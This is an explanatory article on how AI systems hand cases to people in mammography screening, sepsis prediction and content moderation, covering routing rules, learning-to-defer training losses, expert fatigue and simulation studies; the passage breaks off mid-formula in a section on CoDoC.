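# When AI hands decisions to people: deferral in medical imaging, clinical risk scores and harmful-content detection

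## What it means for an AI system to defer to a person

An artificial intelligence (AI) system defers when it leaves a case to a person instead of deciding it alone. Deferral suits work with large numbers of cases, where most are harmless but a mistake on the few that matter is serious. Examples include medical imaging, scoring hospital patients' risk of deterioration, and detecting harmful content online, which now includes conversations with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers in these fields hope to save experts' time or catch more of what experts miss, while keeping people in charge of the cases that software handles badly.

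### A mammogram, a sepsis score and a flagged conversation

European breast screening programmes commonly use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram and settle disagreements by discussion or with a further reader. Around 97% of the images are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software. In September 2026 Vara announced that it had obtained European certification for a system that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), the certification covers only exams that the software classes as clearly normal, and all others go to a radiologist. The software therefore needs no separate answer for "unsure", since doubtful and suspicious exams both go to a radiologist. As a second safeguard, monitoring software tracks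 the equipment, the cancer detection rate and other signals at each clinic, and returns the clinic to full human reading if they leave set limits. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the system immediately.

Sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure in response to infection, needs early treatment but is hard to detect early. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a model that estimates from a patient's electronic record whether sepsis will set in within the next 4 to 48 hours. In the emergency departments of the University of California San Diego, COMPOSER's alerts go to nurses, who review them with the physician and decide on treatment (UC San Diego Health, 2024). The model compares each new record with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the record resembles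 neither group closely enough, for example because measurements are missing or the hospital's patients differ from those the model was trained on, it returns the label "indeterminate" and no risk score. Withholding an answer in this way is called abstention. On past records, COMPOSER abstained in roughly 20% of the time windows it assessed for non-septic patients and 8% of those for septic patients.

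However, a system can abstain without handing the case to anyone in particular. The indeterminate patient stays under the ordinary care of the ward. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a nurse might order more tests when a record has too many gaps.

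OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the clearest account of who decides how to handle chatbot conversations. It says that automated systems scan what ChatGPT users write and do, and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it, ban the user, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI does not state how sure a detector must be before it raises a flag, and conversations below that threshold never reach the staff.

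A flag also determines very little by itself, because the outcome depends on how people respond to it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's systems detected an account belonging to the person later suspected of the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the user to the police.

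### Deferral, triage and advice

These cases differ in how much the AI settles by itself, and it helps to keep three arrangements apart.

Deferral, strictly speaking, means that the AI decides some cases alone and leaves the rest to people. Vara's certified system works this way, although the company markets it as "Autonomous Triage". The AI-supported strategy in AITIC, a Spanish screening trial, did too. Its software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Exams scoring 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, counted as normal without a radiologist's review, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported. The routing rule is the part of a system that decides whether the AI or a person handles each case. It can be a simple cut-off on a score or a second model trained to predict whether the AI or the person will be right.

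In triage, people make every decision, and the AI's score determines how much human attention a case gets or how soon it gets it. In the best-known example, the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Other systems change only the order of the queue. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a hospital where software moved scans with suspected blood clots in the lung up the worklist, and the average wait for a report on scans that did show a clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Moving one scan up delays others, however. In a chest X-ray simulation cited in the same review, the average wait for critical findings fell by more than half, but the longest wait could grow unless the designers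 added a safeguard.

When the AI only advises, a person judges every case with the AI's opinion in view. The review describes an international prostate cancer study in which 61 readers assessed 360 MRI exams with and without AI assistance. With assistance, they found slightly more of the significant cancers and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Advice saves little labour unless it makes each reading faster. It also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong.

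Published reports call all of this "human–AI collaboration". The radiology review places the whole range, from software that marks a suspicious spot to software that works with little oversight, on one spectrum of collaboration, but only deferral lets a case pass without a human decision about it. The review says that a radiologist's final supervision must remain part of all AI-supported work, yet in the same passage it accepts that highly automated systems may filter out the clear-cut cases if the ambiguous ones go to experts. These positions conflict when no radiologist opens an exam, unless "supervision" means monitoring the system as a whole. Vara interprets the European Union's AI Act in roughly this way and presents its site-by-site monitoring as the human oversight that the law requires.

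Some designs are hard to classify as triage or deferral. The review describes a simulated workflow in which the AI replaces the second reader of a mammogram, but only when it agrees with the first. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the exam. This saved up to 87% of second readings. It still counts as triage, because one radiologist has judged every image. The sepsis alert is also triage, because patients who trigger no alert still have doctors and nurses who may notice the illness unaided. In OpenAI's monitoring, software also flags cases and people decide, but nobody is in the clinicians' position to notice a problem in an unflagged conversation. Whatever the company calls this arrangement, it is a form of deferral, because the software in effect clears those conversations alone.

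Unlike advice, deferral also depends on people doing better than the AI on the cases they receive, which they may not. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reported that a Dutch team's routing strategy cut radiologists' workload by 38% with no change in cancer detection. The team also noticed that radiologists made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about. An image that is hard for the AI can be hard for people too. Sending it to a person then provides accountability and perhaps a further test, but improves accuracy less than one might expect.

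### Judging posts and judging chatbots

Harmful-content detection covers two tasks that use the same terms but have little else in common. In the first, an LLM checks what people post on a social network or in a comment section against the platform's rules, and the platform removes the post, leaves it up or passes it to a human moderator. In the second, people or classifiers (models that sort text into categories) judge what an LLM chatbot writes and what users write to it.

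A post is usually one short text that other users can see and report. A chatbot conversation is private, so no other user can report a threat that the detector misses. It may also run for weeks, and OpenAI notes that a single message can look harmless while the pattern across a long conversation, or several, does not. An LLM that sorts single posts well may therefore be bad at noticing a plan that emerges over forty messages, and results on one task are weak evidence of performance on the other. A platform can take a post down, whereas a chatbot can immediately refuse to answer and its maker can close the account or call the police. A refusal is not a deferral, because no person receives the case.

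### Why most alarms are false

Four measures recur in all three fields, and one example can illustrate them. Take 10,000 cases, of which 60 are true cases (cancers, septic patients or real threats). This is close to the rate in breast screening. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that standard double reading in AITIC found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 exams. Suppose the AI flags cases for a person to judge and clears the rest alone, and that it flags 80% of the true cases and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

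| | AI flags the case, a person decides | AI clears the case alone | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Harmless cases | 149 | 9,791 | 9,940 |
| Total | 197 | 9,803 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Papers on content moderation call this "recall", which can be confusing because in breast screening a recall means calling a woman back for more tests. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the system clears, here 9,791 of 9,940, or 98.5%. That value is realistic, since epocrates, a clinical reference service, gives the same specificity for both groups in MASAI. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 48 of 197, or 24%. The deferral rate is the share of all cases that go to a person, here 197 of 10,000, or about 2%.

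An AI that wrongly flags only 1.5% of harmless cases still produces three false alarms for every true one when the base rate, meaning the share of cases that are true, is this low. Harmless cases outnumber true ones by about 166 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces more false alarms than there are true cases to find. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.75% raises precision only to 39%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of the flags to be correct. If only 6 cases in 10,000 were true, as may well happen with violent plans among chatbot conversations, the original system's precision would be about 3%.

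Real systems show the same pattern. In one emergency department, Shashikumar and colleagues set COMPOSER to a sensitivity of 80%, where it had a specificity of 94.7% and a precision of 13.4%. Human experts have similarly low precision. Double reading in AITIC led to the recall of 4.8% of women, and with 6.3 cancers per 1,000 exams, that means roughly one recalled woman in eight had cancer. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that cleared every case without looking would be right in 99.4% of cases, while the AI in the table is right in 98.4%.

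How much precision a system needs depends on what follows a flag. AITIC's cut-off sent 36.4% of exams to radiologists. In a group of 10,000 exams with 60 cancers, that would be 3,640 exams, fewer than 2% of them with cancer even if the AI missed none. This is tolerable when a flag leads to a radiologist reading an image, but it would not be if a flag led to a police visit. Flagging many exams also makes it less likely that there is a cancer among those nobody reads. Calculating the measures also requires all four cells of the table. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many conversations they came from or how many led to arrests. The number of referrals alone is not enough to calculate precision or sensitivity.

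### What each kind of study can show

Most of the evidence on deferral comes from simulation on past data. Researchers take old cases with known outcomes, apply a routing rule and count what the AI would have cleared or missed. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes one such test on 1,193,197 mammography studies. Simulation measures the AI's own errors well, even rare ones, but it relies on archived decisions that radiologists made under the old routine. It cannot show how they would read if they received only the difficult tenth of the exams. Controlled experiments can show how the AI changes people's judgment, because real people work with it, but their cases are often artificial. In an experiment that the radiology review cites, 30 readers assessed 120 chest X-rays, half of which showed a malignant nodule. Readers who expect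 disease in every second image may search differently than they would if they expected it in one of 150.

Studies of live use measure results at the real base rate but have less control over the comparison. A before-and-after study compares results from before and after a system is introduced. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* did this for COMPOSER with 6,217 septic patients between January 2021 and April 2023, a period when the pandemic also changed emergency care. Other studies observe a running programme and compare cases handled with and without the AI over the same months, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* did at 12 German sites. Whether an exam there entered the AI group depended on what its readers did, not on random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from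 the start.

A paired trial such as AITIC removes that problem by applying both strategies to the same women. In its standard strategy, radiologists made 62,602 readings for 31,301 women, two for each, so the investigators could see which cancers the AI would have missed. But this also means that no woman's exam went unread, so there is no separate group in which to count the cancers that surface later. Counting those requires a randomised trial, which assigns people to one arrangement or the other by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the arrangement. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that MASAI randomised 105,915 women and followed them for interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening was due. However, MASAI tested triage, with at least one radiologist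 reading every exam, so its result is not evidence for a system that leaves exams unread.

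## How a system decides which cases to hand over

Every deferral system needs a routing rule, and the simplest compares one number with a cut-off. More elaborate rules also account for other factors, especially how well the people who receive the cases perform.

### A threshold on confidence

Most classifiers give each answer a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. A system with a confidence threshold keeps the cases that score above it and hands over the rest. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule of this kind, now known as Chow's rule. Chow called abstaining on a case "rejecting" it.

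Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of t, a number between 0 and 1. If the most likely label is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when p is at least 1 − t and reject the case otherwise. With t = 0.1, it answers only when p is at least 90%. No other rule makes fewer errors with the same number of rejections, because every rejected case has a higher risk of error than any accepted one.

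Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. For a case exactly at the cut-off, the system's answer has a probability t of being wrong, so if a slightly stricter cut-off near t = 0.1 rejects 100 more cases, the system makes about 10 fewer errors. Adding up these reductions gives the total number of errors without anyone checking an answer.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If a classifier gives 95% confidence to answers that are right only 85% of the time, it will keep cases it should hand over, and the calculated error rate will be too low. When the probabilities are imperfect, separate cut-offs for each label can do better than a single cut-off.

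### The cost of review and of human error

Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection, as if the person were equally useful on every case. A more general rule has the AI defer when

expected harm from an AI error > cost of the review + expected harm from a human error

Mao, Mohri and Zhong give a compact formula for the penalty for deferring in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). If a mistake by the AI carries a penalty of 1, deferring carries a penalty of α when the expert is wrong, plus a fixed penalty of β for consulting the expert at all. Setting α to 0 leaves only the fixed penalty, which gives Chow's rule again. With α at 1, the AI should defer only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than β. Researchers who test LLMs as content moderators use a similar formula.

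In screening, whether to hand over a scan depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as how likely the error is. Suppose that one missed cancer is as bad as the work of 100 radiologist readings, and that false alarms don't matter. If the AI clears a scan with a 3% chance of cancer, the expected harm equals 3 readings. If it sends the scan to a radiologist who misses a fifth of such cancers, the expected total is 1.6 readings, made up of 1 for the work and 0.6 for the misses. The scan should go to the radiologist, although the AI is 97% sure that it is normal.

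Which cases a system should hand over depends a lot on the people who receive them. In an invented example, an AI gives each of 1,000 scans a low, middle or high risk score, and the accuracy of both the AI and the clinicians is known for each band.

| Risk score | Scans | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if clinicians decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 700 | 693 (99%) | 679 (97%) |
| Middle | 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
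| High | 100 | 90 (90%) | 88 (88%) |
| All | 1,000 | 923 | 937 |

The clinicians do better than the AI only in the middle band. If the AI defers that band and decides the rest, 693 + 170 + 90 = 953 decisions are correct, which is more than either gets alone. The clinicians read 20% of the scans. A confidence threshold of 95% would hand over the high band too, because the AI is right on only 90% of it. The clinicians would then read 100 more scans, and the total would drop to 951. A threshold of 80% happens to select the right band, but it can't be chosen from the AI's confidence alone, because the right threshold also depends on how accurate the clinicians are.

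Deferring the middle band takes 200 readings and corrects 30 results, or nearly seven readings per correction. If avoiding an error is worth less than that many readings, the cost rule leaves all the scans with the AI.

The gain also depends on the clinicians' accuracy on the deferred band. If they get only 70% of those 200 readings right, the total is 693 + 140 + 90 = 923, the same as the AI achieves alone. Below 77%, the total is lower than the 937 that clinicians would get by reading everything at their usual accuracy. A designer would normally take the 85% from archived readings, but these, like any simulation on past data, cannot show how accurate clinicians are when they read only difficult scans.

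### Cases unlike the training data

Both rules depend on estimates from past cases, and those estimates can be badly wrong for a case unlike any of the past ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term ambiguity rejection when a model withholds an answer because it cannot settle the case despite having seen many like it, and novelty rejection when it does so because the case is too different from the training data.

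Ambiguity often remains no matter how much data is added. Healthy and diseased patients may look the same on the measurements the model receives, or the model may be too simple for the true pattern, for example if it can only separate two groups with a straight line when the true boundary is curved. Novelty can come from a broken sensor, a deliberately misleading input, or a gradual change in the cases that arrive. A confidence threshold is a poor guard against novelty because a model can assign high confidence to predictions on inputs very different from its training data.

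The usual remedy is a separate filter that measures how closely a new case resembles the training data and stops unfamiliar cases before the AI gives an answer. COMPOSER, the sepsis model, returns "indeterminate" for unfamiliar records in this way. As Hendrickx and colleagues point out, such a filter works with any AI, and it is easy to see why it stopped a case. However, it doesn't take the AI's actual mistakes into account, so it usually cannot catch ambiguous cases. A rule that uses the AI's confidence score can catch them, but it is only as good as that score. Developers can also build the choice between answering and withholding into the AI itself. This lets them tune both for the same goal, but it requires a new training method and a good knowledge of the model.

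### Learning to defer

Most work on learning to defer also builds the choice into the AI. Learning to defer means training a routing rule on data about when the AI and the person are each right. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel, introduced it. Earlier models could pass on a case, but their designers did not consider what happened to it next. Madras and colleagues added a second decision-maker after the model and took that person's decisions into account in training. Chow's setting is the special case in which deferring to the person carries the same penalty for every input.

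Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the formulation on which much later work builds. Each training example consists of a case x, the right answer y and the expert's answer m. The system has a classifier h, which gives the AI's answer, and a routing rule r, which is 0 if the AI decides and 1 if the expert does. The quantity to minimise is the average over all cases of

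1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1]

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The left-hand product is 1 when the AI decides and is wrong, and the right-hand product is 1 when the expert decides and is wrong. Mistakes that either would have made on the other's cases do not count. In the invented example, deferring the middle band leaves 17 AI errors and 30 clinician errors, so the average is 0.047. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on x as the most likely label is. Designers can replace the error counts with harms and add a term for the expert's time, which leads back to the general cost rule.

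No one can train a neural network directly on this average, because it moves in jumps and training works by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag substitute a smooth loss. They give the network one output for each label and an extra output for "defer", and convert the outputs into shares that add up to 1. For each training case the loss is

−log(share of the true label) − 1[m = y] · log(share of "defer")

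The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the true label's share grows. The second term shrinks as the share of "defer" grows, but it applies only when the expert answered the case correctly. Otherwise, training only teaches the network to give the right answer itself. When both terms apply, they compete because the shares have a fixed sum. In use, the system chooses the output with the largest share.

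With enough data and a flexible enough network, training leads to the best possible rule. Each label's share becomes its probability divided by 1 plus the expert's probability of being right, and the share of "defer" becomes the expert's probability divided by the same number. For a middle-band scan with two possible labels, that gives 0.70/1.85 = 38% for the likelier label, 16% for the other and 0.85/1.85 = 46% for "defer", so the clinician gets the scan. In the high band, the likelier label gets 48% and "defer" 47%, so the AI keeps the scan. Statisticians call a loss consistent if minimising it leads to the best possible rule under these conditions. When Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss in *Predict Responsibly* to more than two labels, it was not consistent, and in one of their image tests it produced a system that never deferred.

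### Training both together, or adding a rule to a fixed AI

Developers can also use the same data in a simpler way. They train the AI alone, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and give each case to the AI or the expert, whichever has the higher predicted chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this method is consistent too, so the argument for training the AI and the deferral rule together depends on the limits of real models and data.

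In one example, a classifier can only draw straight lines, and the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and may fit neither. If it is trained together with the routing rule, it can ignore the group that the expert handles and use its one line for the other. In 200 simulated data sets similar to this example, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than comparing confidences from separately trained models. This gain appeared only when the researchers set the training to ignore the correct answer on cases that the expert got right, and without that adjustment the two methods tied.

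The gains on real data were smaller. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, joint training gained about one point. The gain was larger with only 2,000 training images (70.1% against 62.3%). On 24,783 tweets, some containing hate speech, the methods were practically equal (92.9% and 92.4%). The chest X-ray test used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. Joint training's best AUROC was higher by 0.016 to 0.043 across five findings.

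The expert in that X-ray comparison was simulated with a random number generator. It was always right when the image showed a support device and right 70% of the time otherwise. The advantage of joint training tended to grow with the difference between those two accuracies. This is expected, because an expert who is equally accurate on all cases has no pattern of strengths for the system to learn. Real radiologists are also better at some cases than others, but the differences are probably less clear-cut.

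Deferring only the cases where the AI's confidence fell below a threshold worked worst on the X-rays. Most images lacked the finding, so the AI assigned very high confidence to its negative answers and never deferred them. As a result, the expert never saw the positive images that the AI had labelled negative, a problem that matters in any search for rare cases.

A system can also be accurate overall but make more errors on one group than another, even when its human reviewer is fair. In the tweet test, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged when they were in African-American English and when they were not. The difference in rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system compared their confidences to decide which of them would handle each tweet, the difference rose to 0.449.

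Joint training also fits the AI to particular people, so a change of staff can mean retraining it, which a hospital using a supplier's certified model may be unable to do. A deferral rule added after training leaves the AI unchanged. CoDoC, a system for medical images, uses such a rule and learns from past cases at which AI scores the clinician does better than the AI. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a rule that needs no training. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with several labels indicates that the case is uncertain.

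Neither approach solves the problem of unfamiliar cases. Pearson (2024) notes that learning to defer works poorly on data unlike the AI's training set. The estimate of the expert's accuracy may also be unreliable on such data, since it comes from the same kind of past cases.

### Limits on human time

A rule that sends each case to whoever is more likely to be right may send people more cases than they can read. One solution, which Mozannar and Sontag used in their X-ray test, is to rank the cases by how strongly the rule favours deferral and hand over only those at the top. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) object in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* that ranking requires having all the cases before routing any of them, while patients arrive one at a time. A hospital could set a cut-off using last month's cases, but the workload would then change whenever the mix of cases did.

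Developers can also add a penalty to the training loss for missing a target split of cases between the AI and people. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, aiming for the AI to decide 20% of them. The AI decided none with a penalty weight of 1 and all of them with a weight of 50, and a search between those weights did not settle on one that worked.

Their own method sets the division of work during training. The routing rule, which they call a gating model, gives every case a probability of going to the AI or to each of several experts. Training alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation–maximisation. In the first, the program estimates who should have taken each training case, given who answered it correctly, then shifts these assignments just enough to bring each party's average share within limits set by the developers. In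 the second, it adjusts the gating model towards the shifted assignments and updates the classifier. The finished gating model can route each new case as it arrives.

The same procedure fills in missing expert answers. Standard learning to defer requires every expert to label every training case, which few clinics could manage. Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images labelled by pathologists, using two of the pathologists as the experts. Removing 70% of these experts' labels lowered accuracy, averaged over all divisions of work between AI and people, only from 89.5% to 88.4%. On CIFAR-100, with simulated experts, the same loss of labels lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

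The researchers also measured how dividing the work evenly affects accuracy. The three Chaoyang pathologists were right on 91%, 87% and 99% of images, and the AI on 82%. The researchers set the AI's share at a quarter. Without limits for individuals, the system sent 46% of all images to the best pathologist and 17% and 12% to the other two, and was 97.4% accurate. When the human share was divided evenly, each pathologist received between 23% and 27% of the images, and accuracy fell to 96.4%. On MiceBone, a set of microscope images of mouse bone with eight annotators, dividing the work evenly was more accurate. The annotators who did best on the training images were not the best on the test images, and the unrestricted system had relied on them too heavily.

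The reason for spreading the work evenly is fatigue. AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* quotes Carneiro on a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in one day, when the average was 50. The experiments cannot show that spreading the work prevents such mistakes, because they replay stored labels, so the pathologist with 99% accuracy stays that accurate however many images the system sends. They measure how much accuracy is lost by evening out the workload, about one point in this case, but the benefit remains an assumption. The workload limits also apply to averages over many cases, so they would not by themselves prevent someone from getting too many cases in one afternoon.

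Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues set limits of this kind for systems in which the AI can also combine its answer with a person's instead of handing the case over.

Requiring people to handle a fixed share of cases can cause errors if it ignores who is better at which cases. In the invented example, if a clinic required clinicians to read 40% of the scans, they would have to read all the high-band scans and 100 low-band scans as well as the middle band. The clinicians are slightly worse than the AI on both the high and low bands, so the total would fall from 953 to 949. If clinicians had time for only 100 readings, they would do best to read only middle-band scans, for a total of 938.

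### Experts whose accuracy changes

All the rules so far treat a person's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) collects evidence that it can change over time. In a workshop where 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms, specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Accuracy can also fall in trivial tasks. Among the people who labelled CIFAR-10 photographs for an earlier study, Mou and colleagues found nine who had passed the attention checks but were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first.

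A fixed rule in effect uses the person's average accuracy, so it defers too little when the person is fresh and too much when they are tired. Mou and colleagues let the "defer" output depend on time as well as on the case. One version learns a separate "defer" output for each position in the working session. The other feeds the person's record of right and wrong answers so far into a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case.

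| Task (simulated experts) | Measure | Fixed rule | Time-aware rule (recurrent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, three annotators | Accuracy | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | AUROC | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | AUROC | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, steady decline | Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | Accuracy | 91.1% | 92.5% |
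| Hate speech, improvement with practice | Accuracy | 93.0% | 93.9% |

These results show that drift can matter, but not how much it matters in a clinic. For the X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of a working week from a study of fatigue in trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make the differences between the methods visible. They invented the hate-speech curves. In all the simulations, the expert's accuracy depends only on time, but tired people may well fail first on the hard cases, which are the ones a deferral system sends them. The best evidence comes from replaying the real answers of the three photograph annotators, which gave gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be chance.

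Most of the benefit came from accounting for how people's performance typically changes during a session. When the researchers withheld all feedback on the photograph annotators' answers, average accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when a person departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets it only for cases that it has deferred and whose answers someone later checks. A system that has stopped deferring to a tired radiologist therefore cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending a case to check for this. They also warn that employers could use such performance records to monitor individual workers.

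### When more experts make the system worse

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding experts can make a system less accurate when it is trained with the usual losses, even though it could ignore anyone who adds nothing. In the main test, an AI classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that includes 120 breeds of dog. Each simulated expert was 85% accurate on five breeds of its own, 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As the pool grew from 4 experts to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with one common loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another.

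The cause is the way Mozannar and Sontag's loss sets the shares. With several experts, the network has a "defer" output for each, and every expert who answered a training case correctly adds a term to the loss. Each label's share then settles at its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. For a middle-band scan, again with labels at 70% and 30%, one expert who is right 85% of the time gives the labels shares of 38% and 16%. With ten such experts, the divisor is 9.5 and the shares shrink to 7.4% and 3.2%. The order is still correct, so the loss is still consistent and unlimited data would give the right rule. But the network now has to learn a difference of 4 points instead of 22, and with limited data it often fails. Liu and colleagues call this underfitting, because the classifier fails to learn even what could be learned from its training data.

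Adding human experts had the same effect. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7%, even though people decided more of the images, with the AI's share falling from 61% to 44%.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one expert per training case, the one the network already scores highest among those who answered correctly. The divisor can then never exceed 2, however large the pool. With PiCCE, the ImageNet error rate fell slightly, from 42.1% with 4 experts to 41.3% with 20. On MiceBone, with eight annotators, the error rate was 13.4%.

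Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that picking a winner lowers the score of every other expert during training, including those who were right, because all the outputs share one total. A small early lead can therefore become permanent, and a specialist who is the best choice for a few rare cases may never receive them, even though hospitals have specialists in large part for such cases.

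One proposed training loss scores labels and experts separately, so they no longer compete. The label shares add up to 1 among themselves, and each expert has an independent output that estimates only how likely that expert is to be right. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this loss did better than the standard one in all 36 matched comparisons. Developers can also use it in two stages, training the AI first and then adding the experts' outputs on a separate network, so that the number of experts doesn't affect how well the AI learns its own task.

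## Simulated deferral on past medical images

In several simulations on past medical images, deferral did better than either doctors or AI alone. Hospitals and screening programmes already keep most of the data these simulations need: the images, the clinicians' decisions and, in many cases, a later diagnosis.

### Two thresholds on German mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested an arrangement they called "decision referral" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They used the 1,193,197 mammography studies mentioned earlier, which were past exams from the German screening programme. The AI scores each exam from 0 to 1. Exams below a lower threshold count as normal, exams above an upper threshold count as suspicious, and the rest are given a radiologist's recorded decision. Vara, the company whose certified system now clears some mammograms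 alone, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

The researchers set the thresholds on one part of the data, then tested them on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that were not involved in developing the AI. They weighted the results to match the real mix of exams.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly clears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
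| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, set to clear the most exams | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI did worse than the average radiologist on both measures when it decided every exam, but letting it decide only some of them improved both. It was more accurate than the radiologists on exams with scores beyond either threshold. Its weaker judgments were mostly on exams with scores between the thresholds, which radiologists decided instead.

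The sensitivities are relative to double reading. The data include only cancers that the screening programme found, so two readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. A single reader flagged 87.2% of these cancers before the two conferred. The AI could detect cancers that one reader had overlooked, but the data contain none that both missed, so they can't show how many of those the AI would have found or confidently cleared.

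The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the AI's confident classifications, including its false alarms. In the proposed product, radiologists would make the final decision. They would see a prefilled normal report for exams with low scores, and a warning if they cleared an exam with a very high score. Leibig and colleagues therefore simulated deferral to estimate the value of a product that was closer to advice. Researchers could observe what radiologists actually did in the later study of live screening at 12 German sites, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

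### How CoDoC finds the cases to hand over

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) brought deferral to wider clinical attention in 2023. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. They designed it as an add-on for AI products that a hospital is not allowed or able to alter. It learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision, and whether a biopsy or another test showed that the patient had the disease. It never uses the image. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, the developers wanted it to run on a single computer and to need only a few hundred examples.

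The AI has a cut-off above which it calls a scan suspicious. The developers also choose a weight λ between 0 and 1, which sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. For each possible score, CoDoC estimates the advantage of deferring, which is the change in

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

when the clinician decides the cases with that score instead of the AI. Below the cut-off the AI would clear the case, so the clinician makes a difference only by flagging it. The advantage there is

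λ × (share of all diseased patients who have this score and whom the clinician flags) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician flags)

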